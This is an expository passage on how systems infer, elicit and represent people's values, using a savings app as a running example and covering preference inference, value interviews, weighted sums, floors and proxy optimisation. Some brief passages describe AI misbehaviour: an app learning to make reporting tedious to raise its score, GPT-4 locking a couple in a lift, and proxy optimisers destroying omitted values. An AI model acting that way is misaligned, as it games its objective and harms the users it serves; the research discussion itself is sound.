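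### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Most nudging systems infer values from what people do. Records of clicks, purchases and settings cost almost nothing to collect, cover every user and show decisions with real consequences. But a user may keep an 8 percent pension contribution for three years and go overdrawn every winter for several reasons. She may care more about saving for her pension than about overdraft fees. She may prefer ready cash but never open the settings. Or she may believe she can take the money out whenever she likes. The app should leave her alone in the first case, lower the default in the second and explain the terms in the third, yet its records are the same in all three.

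Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) show how deep this problem goes in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, which gives what she does in every possible situation. A reward function $R$ represents what she values, and a planner $p$ represents how she turns values into action, including all her biases. So

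$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. Many pairs fit perfectly:

- She values doing exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She values nothing at all, and acts from fixed habits.
- She values the opposite of what a sensible observer would suppose, and always fails to get it. For any pair $(p, R)$ that fits, define a new planner by $p'(R) = p(-R)$. Then $p'(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(p', -R)$ fits just as well.

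More data cannot rule out these pairs, because each already matches everything she would ever do. When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't help here, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of a human being, with many values and a long list of biases, is probably more complicated.

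People work out each other's goals from behaviour all the time, but they do it by relying on assumptions, for example that a person who swears after pressing a button didn't mean to press it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs some such assumption and can't get it from the behaviour itself. Experiments have the same limit. If a user keeps whichever rate is the default, her behaviour doesn't show which rate is better for her. The designers would learn more by telling her the withdrawal terms and asking her to choose, provided they are willing to assume that an informed choice is better evidence of what she values.

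### A wrong model of the person

A system that infers values from behaviour contains an assumption about how people make mistakes, even if its builders never wrote it down. Often the assumption is that people mostly choose what they want. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of addiction. Someone who would ideally like to be free of an addiction may still give a thumbs up to whatever feeds it and a thumbs down to a system that tries to help.

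A small calculation shows how this corrupts what the system learns. Suppose that a shop's app suggests cigarettes to Ted, Sunstein's smoker who wishes he could stop, and that he buys them on seven visits out of ten. The app starts with no view on whether he values smoking or quitting, and its designers assume that customers do what they value 80 percent of the time. The odds that Ted values smoking are then

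$$\frac{0.8^7 \times 0.2^3}{0.2^7 \times 0.8^3} = 4^4 = 256$$

to 1. Now suppose the designers had known that smokers who want to quit give in on 70 percent of such occasions, while contented smokers buy on 90 percent. The same ten visits would give odds of almost 5 to 1 that Ted wants to quit. With the wrong assumption, more data only makes the app more confident. After a hundred visits in the same proportion, the odds in favour of smoking exceed a trillion trillion to 1.

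Engineers often recommend that a system stay uncertain about what people want. Dragan agrees that this protects against coincidences in the data, but says a system will still infer the wrong goals if the feedback is systematically biased. Ted's case supports this, since the app began uncertain and still became almost certain of the wrong answer. A better estimate of how often people who want to quit give in has to come from outside the purchase records, for instance from asking customers like Ted.

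### What language models pick up from a person's choices

Language models contain a great deal of information about people, so they might supply the missing assumptions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. Its example is a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learns the patient's value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learns the surface pattern will recommend family doctors, including those who explain nothing.

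In the benchmark, a language model reads up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user always picks an option that pairs one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm in a formal style, over an option that pairs a different value with the opposite feature, such as justice in an informal style. The researchers then swap the styles, so that avoiding harm is paired with informality and justice with formality, and the model predicts which option the user will pick. Over nine models and more than 100,000 trials, the models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They did no better with 40 examples than with a handful. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33 percent, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, apparently because they focused on the surface features when reasoning.

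Value and style always go together in the examples, so both predictions fit the evidence equally well, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. These figures therefore measure which explanation a model favours when the examples support both. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a worst case and accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one. In one of their checks, people who had been told the user's value predicted the value-matching option in 91 percent of trials. Nobody knows how well people would do from the examples alone. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

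The result still matters for nudging, because nudging systems create such coincidences themselves. If the savings app happens to offer smaller contributions in short prompts and larger ones in long prompts, a user who needs cash will keep accepting the short prompts. A language model may infer that she likes brevity and write her a short prompt for a larger contribution. Designers can reduce this risk by varying wording and content independently. They can also state the user's values in the model's instructions, since the models matched options to values well when given the values explicitly.

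### Interviews by a language model

A language model can also do the asking, which makes something like an interview affordable for every user. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to in making a choice and cares about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open, but what she values is a place where the two of them can talk intimately. The procedure has four steps:

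1. The participant picks one of three difficult questions that a user might put to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and says what the chatbot should take into account.
2. The interviewer asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, and turns slogans into personal experience by asking for stories or role models. It writes the result on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
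3. The participant reads three short stories, also by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's, and judges whether that person became wiser.
4. Where most participants agree, the software draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one in that context. The result is a *moral graph*.

Judgements can build on one another. If one participant finds A wiser than B and another finds D wiser than A, support for A also counts towards D, much as a search engine gives more weight to links from well-linked pages. The 500 interviews produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the typical participant took 15 minutes. Overall, 97 percent of participants reached a card, and even those who began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder" could usually do so. About 89 percent felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position.

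Those ratings show that people accepted the process, which is important if the graph is to guide a public system, but not that the graph is right. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A team could check for this by showing half the participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If both halves approve, they are responding to the storytelling.

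Nudging systems face a further difficulty. The graph records what a group thinks a chatbot should consider when it advises somebody. A user of the savings app may belong to the minority whose value others judged less wise, but the app's designers have chosen her own judgement as the standard. They could use a moral graph to help decide what to ask her about, but they would still need her answer.

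Blair and colleagues use a language model to learn one person's meaning of a value. In their main study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid of four orchards, one of them its own, and said whether it behaved respectfully. The software first showed each participant a few very different episodes. GPT-4 Turbo then suggested what the participant might be basing the judgement on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and other things to consider, such as whether it picked up litter. Finally, the participant explained an episode that was hard for the model to classify.

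The participants meant different things by respect. They used 12 criteria, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A network trained on 630 judgements from everyone did no better than chance (48 percent), while networks trained on 30 judgements from one person reached 59 percent. The conversational system reached 68 percent after about 16 minutes of dialogue, but only 59 percent when it used just what participants had said before they reflected. Conversation helped less in the self-driving car study, where people agreed more. The conversational system reached 65 percent there, compared with 79 percent for networks trained on 30 choices and 77 percent for a network trained on everyone's choices. Conversation seems most useful when people use the same word for different things and the designers don't know in advance which features matter.

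Part of the gain from reflection may be due to participants changing their views during the conversation. Several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and participants gave the judgements used for testing only after the conversation, so the version without reflection was predicting their later views from their earlier ones. The suggestions may have helped people discover what they already thought, or may have steered them towards different views. Collecting judgements before and after the conversation, and again some weeks later, would help distinguish these possibilities.

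### Repairing the user model in conversation

Some of what a system learns about a person's values will be wrong or will go out of date, whichever method it uses to learn them. *User-model repair* means that the system and the user find the faulty part together and correct it. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) proposes this for behaviour support agents, which help people to exercise more or eat better. Such an agent keeps an explicit model of the user's goals, the values behind them and the desires that conflict with them. *AI Alignment Dialogues* argues that talking to users suits these agents better than observing them, because the agents support the behaviour that users want in future. For example, when someone installs an app to exercise more, their past behaviour mostly shows them not exercising.

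When a user rejects an agent's advice, it can be hard to find out what the agent got wrong. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, by Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, considers a user who rejects a suggested run because it is raining. The agent may not have noticed the rain, or it may need to learn that she prefers not to run in the rain or that she never does. In the paper's design, the agent states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind its advice, and the user points to the part that is wrong. If that part follows from something the agent treats as certain, the agent shows her the relevant facts and she deletes the false one. If it was only an assumption, she says what the agent should have assumed instead. The agent then looks for why it didn't assume that, and the user corrects the cause, which may be a wrong order of preferences, a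 missing rule or a condition the agent thought wasn't met.

This goes further than the thumbs-down button on the household energy dashboard, which changed the strategy but never the goal. Wolff and colleagues have not yet tested the dialogue with users. They also leave open how to tell a lasting change from a single exception. If a user of the savings app skips a month to pay for a wedding, the app should not treat this as a sign that she has stopped caring about her pension.

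Chen and colleagues compared three ways for a chatbot to question people. Their 234 online participants each named a health goal and three situations in which they might fail to keep to it, then discussed one of these situations with the chatbot. One group answered a series of open "why" questions. A second answered open questions about the social setting, the circumstances and their personal values, and a third answered the same questions as the second by choosing from menus. The chatbot then summarised their reasons. People who used the menus rated the summary less complete (3.78 out of 5) than those who answered the same questions in their own words (4.17). People asked the "why" questions enjoyed the conversation least, and felt less proud of themselves afterwards than those who answered the more specific open questions.

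Even a direct question about values produced little new information. About half of the answers contained something new, and only 30 percent of those concerned personal values, so roughly one answer in seven gave the chatbot new information about the person's values. By the fourth question in the "why" series, only 27 percent of answers contained anything new. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a menu and following it with an open question. The chatbot only repeated what people had told it, and no working agent changed its behaviour, so the experiment didn't test whether better answers lead to better advice.

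These conversations can also hurt people. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) reports focus groups in which people often felt judged or guilty when an agent questioned them about their values, and some found explicit talk of values passive-aggressive. If an app asks "Why is your retirement not important to you?" after a missed payment, the user is likely to want to close it, and the question will reveal little else. "Did something come up this month, or would you like a lower amount from now on?" is easier to answer and separates an exception from a lasting change.

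### Choosing and combining methods

The choice of method depends on what the team already knows and on how much of users' time it can fairly ask for.

| Situation | Method | Main cost | Typical error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team doesn't know which values are at stake | Interviews and workshops | Hours of skilled work for each small group | Too few people, who adapt their requests to what they think the system can do | A new group raises important values that the first did not |
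| Many people have written about the topic | Value list built by annotators (Axies) | Days of annotators' time | The list reflects how the annotators read and who writes | Two annotators label the same text differently |
| The team wants to compare broad priorities across many people | Questionnaire (Schwartz) | Minutes per person | Values too general to guide a decision | People with the same scores want opposite things |
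| The values are clear but their weights are not | Trade-off or pairwise choices | A dozen or more choices per person | Missing values and forced rankings | Choices change with the wording, or a small improvement settles nothing |
| People use the same word for different things | Interview by a language model, with examples | About 15 minutes per person, plus computing | The interviewer leads the person | Answers change with another model or a reversed story |
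| The system has records but cannot ask | Inference from behaviour | Very little | Mistakes and habits pass for values | People choose differently once they know the terms |
| A user rejects the system's advice | Repair dialogue | The user's patience | A single exception passes for a lasting change | The new advice fails once the exception has passed |

A second method helps only if it is wrong about different people than the first. Suppose the savings app's team wants to know which users need more ready cash, and that a short interview and a check of bank records are each wrong about 20 percent of users. If the errors are independent, then out of 100 users, both methods will be right about 64, both will be wrong about 4, and they will disagree about 32. The team can ask those 32 again, which leaves few hidden errors. But if the team replaces the interview with a record of who kept the default,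 and that record is wrong about the same people as the bank records, the two methods will agree about everyone and the team won't see that both are wrong about 20.

Two language models may not be independent either. In the tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 74 percent of the time, compared with the 58 percent expected if each had followed the value in a random 30 percent of cases.

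For the savings app, it would be sensible to hold a few workshops with salaried and freelance users first, then give new users a handful of choices between plans based on the workshops. Bank records, if users agree to share them, can show where those answers may no longer fit. If a user has said she can spare 8 percent and then goes overdrawn twice, the app should show her both facts and ask what she wants, rather than choosing a compromise such as 6 percent. She may have misjudged her budget, or she may have had one expensive month and still want to save 8 percent.

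## Writing values into a form a system can use

Suppose a user tells the savings app's designers that she wants a decent income at seventy and enough ready cash for her mother's care costs. The app can't calculate with that sentence. Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, describe how engineers turn such wishes into numbers. The people concerned agree on labels for their values, such as "safety" in a traffic system. The engineers then choose features they can observe, such as the number and severity of accidents, and write functions that score those features. Each step can leave out part of what the person meant. If the app measures ready cash by the user's bank balance, it will overlook a brother who would lend her money. The designers must then decide how to combine the scores.

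### Weighted sums

The usual method is a *weighted sum*. The designers score each option on each value, multiply each score by a weight that reflects the value's importance, and add up the results. Suppose the app scores two monthly contributions out of ten:

| Monthly saving | Later income | Ready cash | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
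| £50 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

With a weight of 0.7 on later income and 0.3 on ready cash, the app picks £150. With equal weights, it picks £50. If $w$ is the weight on later income and $1-w$ the weight on ready cash, £150 leads by

$$[9w + (1-w)] - [5w + 6(1-w)] = 9w - 5$$

points, so the choice switches at $w = 5/9$, or about 0.56.

The designers estimate $w$ from the user's choices between plans, and their estimate will be somewhat wrong. If the estimate is 0.7, her true weight could be as low as 0.56 and the app would still pick the right plan. If the estimate is 0.58, an error of 0.03 can change the answer. By the formula, a user whose true weight is 0.5 loses half a point when the app picks £150, while one whose true weight is 0.3 loses 2.3 points. A small error can change the plan only near the switching point, where the loss from the wrong plan is small. Serious harm requires a large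 error, such as applying a salaried employee's weights to a freelancer. A team should work out the switching point before it decides how many questions to ask.

Errors in the scores matter too. If saving £50 leaves enough to cover the care costs and should score 8 for ready cash, the switching point rises to 7/11, or about 0.64, and a user with a weight of 0.6 should now get the £50 plan. Weights are also meaningful only relative to the scales they multiply. If the designers double both scores for ready cash, to 2 and 12, but keep the weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals become 6.9 and 7.1 and the app picks the £50 plan, although neither the plans nor the user has changed. A slider labelled "How important is ready cash to you?" therefore produces a number the app can't safely use. Asking users to choose between concrete plans avoids the problem because they compare actual amounts of money.

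Some sensible options can never get the highest total under a weighted sum. Suppose that saving £100 scores 6 for later income and 4 for ready cash. Neither £50 nor £150 beats it on both values, and many people would like the compromise. But it beats £150 only if $w$ is below 1/2, and £50 only if $w$ is above 2/3, so no weight gives it the highest total. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of tests for software that balances several objectives, notes that most learning systems of this kind use weighted sums because they are simple, even though they miss such compromises.

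*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the more serious objection that a high score on one value can offset a severe violation of another. A contribution that scored 10 for later income and 0 for ready cash would total 7.0 with the original weights and beat all three plans, even if it left the user unable to pay her rent.

### Strict rankings and floors

Ranking the values is one way to prevent such offsets. In a strict ranking, as *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a lower value counts only when the options tie on every higher one. If later income came first, the app would advise the user to save £150, and it would prefer £151 however badly she needed the extra pound. If ready cash came first, it would advise her to save nothing. Amounts of money rarely tie exactly, so the lower value would almost never count, and few people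 treat pensions and cash this way.

A *floor*, or minimum level that the system may not trade away, is usually closer to what people mean when they call something essential. A floor of 3 on ready cash rules out £150, which scores 1, so the app picks £50 from the original pair whatever the weights. If £100 is also available, it meets the floor, and with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it beats £50 by 5.4 to 5.3. The app then picks £100, a compromise that no weighted sum could choose without the floor.

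The designers can get the floor wrong too, though a wide range of floors works in this case. With the original two plans, the app chooses £50 for any floor above 1 and up to 6. If the floor is above 6, neither plan passes, and the app needs a fallback, such as leaving the contribution alone and asking the user. A floor is harder to defend when an option just misses it. A plan that scores 2.9 for ready cash fails, even if it would greatly improve her pension.

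The designers must also specify whether the floor applies on average or every month. If a contribution's score for ready cash alternates between 6 and 0, it averages 3 and passes, but the user runs out of money every other month. Chance can also lead the software to choose badly. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulated agent had to save time while keeping its score on another objective at 0.88 or higher. Choosing one step at a time, it settled on a policy that was, on average, worse than another available policy on at least one objective and better on neither.

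It also matters who sets the floor. *Position* (2026) argues that AI developers should put a non-negotiable floor first, and accepts that this would rule out a great many preferences that people actually have. That is easier to justify when the floor protects other people. If a user of the savings app knowingly chooses to live on very little for a year, designers who impose a floor will overrule her, whereas a floor she set herself will remind her of her own limit. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences, since what counts as "better" depends on who is asking and why. But what counts as "too little cash" also depends on the person, and differs between a freelancer and an employee with sick pay.

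### Rules tied to context

The designers can let the weights and floors change with the user's situation. One rule might put a weight of 0.7 on later income in ordinary months and 0.4 in months with a large care bill. The app can then respond to a change in her needs without treating it as a change in her values. But somebody has to foresee the situations that matter and specify what happens when two coincide, for example when a large bill arrives in the same month as a pay rise. This gets harder with each circumstance added, since ten yes-or-no circumstances allow 1,024 combinations.

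Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that contextual rules can also give a system an incentive to influence the context. In an ordinary month, the app's best plan scores 6.6. In a month with a large care bill, its best plan is £50, which scores 5.6. If the app tries to maximise its total score over the year, it gains a point whenever the user doesn't report such a bill, so it could learn to make reporting tedious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have no preference between contexts, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

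### Uncertain weights and unsettled values

Instead of a single weight, the app can store several candidates with a probability for each. Suppose it gives a 60 percent chance to a weight of 0.7 on later income and a 40 percent chance to 0.4. The expected lead of £150 is then

$$0.6 \times 1.3 - 0.4 \times 1.4 = 0.22$$

points, which is exactly what the app would get from the average weight of 0.58. If the app only calculates averages, the probabilities add nothing. They become useful when the app also takes account of the 40 percent chance that £150 is the wrong plan, for instance in deciding whether to ask the user first. Even then, they cover only the possibilities that the designers included. If every candidate model ignores how quickly she can withdraw her money, the probabilities will still add up to 100 percent.

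A probability distribution also assumes that the user has a true weight to discover, and she may not have one. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that systems designed to optimise cannot recognise when options are *incommensurable*, as law and philosophy were for Raskoff's undecided student. A weighted sum always produces a winner or a tie. The main alternative is the *Pareto front*, which lists every option for which no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. If one plan scores 9 and 1 on two values and another scores 8.9 and 6, both belong on the list, though hardly anyone would hesitate between them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also warns that using the Pareto front loses a lot of information.

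Wang suggests storing several sets of weights, each a reasonable way for the person to balance her values, and treating an option as better only if it scores higher under every set. Suppose the user could reasonably give later income a weight anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.5, £50 wins by 0.5 points, and at 0.6, £150 wins by 0.4, so the app records the choice as unsettled. If a tax change then raises the income score of £150 from 9 to 9.1, each option still wins at one of the two weights, whereas the same change would have broken an exact tie. Designers can therefore record a choice as "not settled", as Raskoff's test of small improvements requires.

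Wang presents this as a concept and hasn't tested it. In the app's files, a range of reasonable weights could look just like a range of guesses, so the designers need to label which it is. The user's behaviour alone won't show whether she has made up her mind. Further questions will help if she has and the designers just don't know what she thinks, but they may push her into an answer if she hasn't.

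### Text that a language model interprets

The designers could skip the numbers and instruct a language model to "help the user save for retirement while leaving her enough ready cash". The user can read this and correct it, and the model can apply it to situations that nobody listed. But "enough" is ambiguous. If it means enough for this month's bills, the model may suggest saving £150, but if it also covers repairing a broken boiler, £50. Naming the value doesn't settle what it requires. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a polluting factory, which people can defend or oppose in the name of the same community.

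In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After they told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple inside the lift to protect them. When told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, because continued confinement might do more harm than good.

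In a larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other and gave them to twelve models. In over 70,000 cases, the responses diverged substantially across most of the models. The researchers also had three models judge whether answers by OpenAI's models complied with the company's written specification. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, largely because they interpreted the principles differently. The requests were deliberately difficult, so everyday ones should cause less disagreement. But a team most needs to check its system on difficult cases, and it can't rely on a second model to interpret the instructions as the team meant them.

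He and colleagues found that rewriting ambiguous rules, or telling the model how to interpret them, made interpretations more consistent in 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The savings app's designers could replace "enough ready cash" with a floor stated in words, such as "enough to pay this month's bills and care costs and have £200 left". This should make the advice more consistent, but even a sum everyone agrees on could be too low for this user.

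Some developers use written principles to train a model rather than to instruct it. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that this training usually reduces the principles to one score for each response. The written principles may therefore look richer than the value model that shapes the system.

### One model for everyone or one for each person

All these forms can represent one user or many. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) measured how much less accurately a single shared model matches people's choices than several group models do. They used nine choices between train routes from each of 388 travellers in Switzerland and scored the routes for speed, low cost and comfort. A single set of weights, almost entirely on comfort, matched 80.7 percent of the choices. Three sets, with each traveller assigned to the one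 that fitted best, matched 84.5 percent. About 262 travellers were in a group that valued comfort, 88 in one that mainly valued speed and 38 in one that mainly valued low cost.

The gain in accuracy is small, but the shared model gave almost no weight to what mattered most to nearly a third of the travellers. The groups were also plausible, because business travellers were unusually common in the time group and shoppers in the cost group, although the software had no information about the purpose of the trips. The results for comfort are less certain, because in 28 percent of comparisons the researchers let the software determine which route was more comfortable.

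Sometimes a single score also cannot represent the combined preferences of several people. Suppose one user ranks the contributions £50, £100, £150, from best to worst. A second ranks them £100, £150, £50, and a third £150, £50, £100. Two of the three prefer £50 to £100, two prefer £100 to £150, and two prefer £150 to £50. A score that matched these majorities would have to be higher for £50 than for £100, higher for £100 than for £150, and higher for £150 than for £50, which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that describing the options in more detail cannot remove such a cycle.

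Separate models avoid this, but Swaminathan and Danks (2024) note in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* that a system may have too little data about each person. They also identify a subtler danger when a system adapts to individuals but is judged by an outside measure of success. In their example, a doctor who enjoys interesting surgery tends to judge patients sicker than they are, so a diagnostic system learns to describe them as healthier to compensate. Similarly, if the savings app's owners judge it by the total saved, and a user always cuts its suggestions by a third, the app may adapt to her habit by suggesting £150 to get £100, without adopting her values.

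The savings app can reasonably start by assigning each new user to one of a few groups, since her dozen choices between plans will give only a rough estimate of her weights. It can rely more on her own answers as they accumulate. It should also let her see which group she is in and switch to another.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

A weight records how much the user cares about ready cash but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of methods that try to align AI with people's preferences. A preference, they argue, only ranks one option above another. It may reflect a habit, a liking or a considered judgement. People construct their preferences from reasons, using concepts such as health and honesty that both describe and evaluate. A system that stores only the resulting ranking has little basis for predicting how the person would judge a new kind of option.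 If it turns the ranking into a single score for every outcome, it also assumes that she can always trade one value off against another.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, so it is unclear which ones a system should follow. The user may want cash this week and a pension over her lifetime.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately under each value, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides, even though some pairs of options may still be unranked. They also want AI assistants to follow socially agreed standards of good assistance rather than simply satisfy preferences. They accept single scores for narrow tasks in which people readily make trade-offs, such as buying groceries or planning travel. Choosing between a slightly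 larger pension and a few more meals out is probably such a task, but choosing between the pension and keeping one's mother out of a care home is not.

Wang replies that agreed standards can conflict too, and so lead to the same hard choices. He also expects preferences to remain important because data about them are abundant, and because the alternatives tend to depend more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

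In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also object that preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. Economists can exclude distorted choices, as Bernheim and Rangel do, but they can't tell from the preferences alone which choices to exclude. A list of principles written in plain text has a similar fault, because it can include political slogans as easily as values.

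Edelman and colleagues call for *thick models of value*, which limit what can count as a value and record how values support one another. Under such a model, "acquiring wealth" might not count as a value because wealth is only a means to something else, and a new value might replace an old one only if it corrects an error or omission. One of their examples is the moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues built from interviews.

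In the savings app, a thick model would record the user's reasons for wanting ready cash, including the promise she made about her mother's care. If an insurer offered to cover the care costs, the app could work out that she might now need less cash. If her mother died, it would have a reason to ask about the contribution again. If the app stored only a weight of 0.3, it couldn't tell when the reason for that weight no longer applied.

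The main objection is that such models are harder to check and to optimise. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe them as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. An auditor can calculate that the weighted sum switches at 5/9. To audit the thick model, she would have to judge whether the app had drawn the right conclusion from a promise, and Zhang's three models often gave different answers to questions of that kind. Optimisation software must also compare very large numbers of options, and it can get stuck if the model leaves many pairs unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that any representation of preferences has to balance expressiveness against practicality. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation.

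Edelman and colleagues can fairly answer that a structured record is easier to inspect than a plain instruction or a neural network. The Swiss rail study supports them, but it also shows that a model that is easier to inspect can be less accurate. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained a network on the travellers' choices without requiring it to respect the meanings of speed, cost and comfort, it matched 96.4 percent of choices, compared with 84.5 percent for their model with three groups. But the network's internal scores for those values agreed with the researchers' definitions about half the time or less, so nobody could use them to explain a recommendation. The less accurate model may be better for a nudging system, because a user can object to the weight it gives comfort, which isn't possible when the model is thousands of unlabelled numbers.

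The savings app doesn't need a full thick model to use this idea. It can set contributions using a floor and a few weights, so that the user or an auditor can recalculate each contribution. Beside the floor and weights, it can store the user's explanation of them and the date she gave it. When her spending changes sharply, the app can show her that explanation and ask whether it still holds. If the language model monitoring her spending flags a change by mistake, she gets an unnecessary question, and her contribution stays the same until she answers.

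## Choosing what the system optimises: harm from omitted values and poor proxies

Even when designers specify a user's values carefully, the selection rule needs a quantity it can calculate, and some values are hard to measure. The savings app can project retirement income to the pound, but it can't measure how much better a user sleeps with three months' wages in the bank. Designers are tempted to optimise what they can measure and hope that this serves the user's other values too. This is risky because of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives the example of a university department that counts publications. Its research improves at first, but then its members start submitting many variations of the same paper to journals.

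Designers can use a few mathematical models to predict when a measure will fail or how much harm will follow, which they can't do from the law alone. The predictions depend on assumptions that a team can compare with its own system.

### A model of omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum, $b_i$, below which it cannot fall. The designers give the system a proxy $\tilde U$ that rises with only $J < L$ of the attributes and ignores the rest. $U$, $C$ and $\tilde U$ are all continuous. The system then changes the world step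 by step, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 concerns the attributes that the designers left out. If the system settles at a state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

To prove this, suppose the proxy is at its highest value but some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The system could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so it was not at its highest value.

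Theorem 2 states when this becomes costly. Optimisation is *$u$-costly* if pushing the proxy to its limit leaves the person with utility of $u$ or less. The theorem holds that the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact for every $u$ if and only if, for every $u$, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$. *Compact* means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. So the theorem guarantees harm under two conditions: trade-offs between attributes must eventually turn bad, and an omitted attribute must have far enough to fall. Diminishing returns are a common reason for the first condition, since each further gain in an attribute then adds less utility or costs more of something else.

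Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a cap that represents limited user attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only A and B in the proxy.

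A floor of zero for each attribute makes the example easier to work through, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only from zero upwards. Suppose the feed starts in chronological order at (2, 2, 6, 7.48), with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. The system then raises A and B equally and lets C and D shrink in proportion.

| A and B, each | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
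|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7.48 | 4 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 4.42 | 5.52 | 10 | 19.9 |
| 6.8 | 1.72 | 2.14 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20, and the system passes close to it. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. Most of the damage comes late. The last 5 percent of the proxy's rise lowers utility by 3.4 points, because near the limit each small gain in revenue uses up a lot of diversity and well-being. A team that watched only the proxy would see steady progress, although utility rose only at first.

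### When an omission does harm

Whether utility rises or falls depends on where the system starts. If it starts at (0, 0, 10, 0), a feed with great diversity and nothing else, optimising the same proxy again leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and this time utility rises from 10 to 14.1. Theorem 1 still holds, and the system still destroys all the diversity, but the gains outweigh the loss.

Theorem 2 shows that optimisation would be harmful if an omitted attribute could fall low enough, but Neth objects that the attribute may reach a floor first. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible level, although an optimiser can surely harm people even if there is a limit to how bad their lives can get.

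Neth's alternative condition, *Actual Balance*, compares the outcome with the starting point. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than at the start. In the recommender, utility without diversity is at most 17.3, reached when the other three attributes are at 5.77 each. The condition therefore holds from (2, 2, 6, 7.48), where utility is 17.5, and fails from (0, 0, 10, 0).

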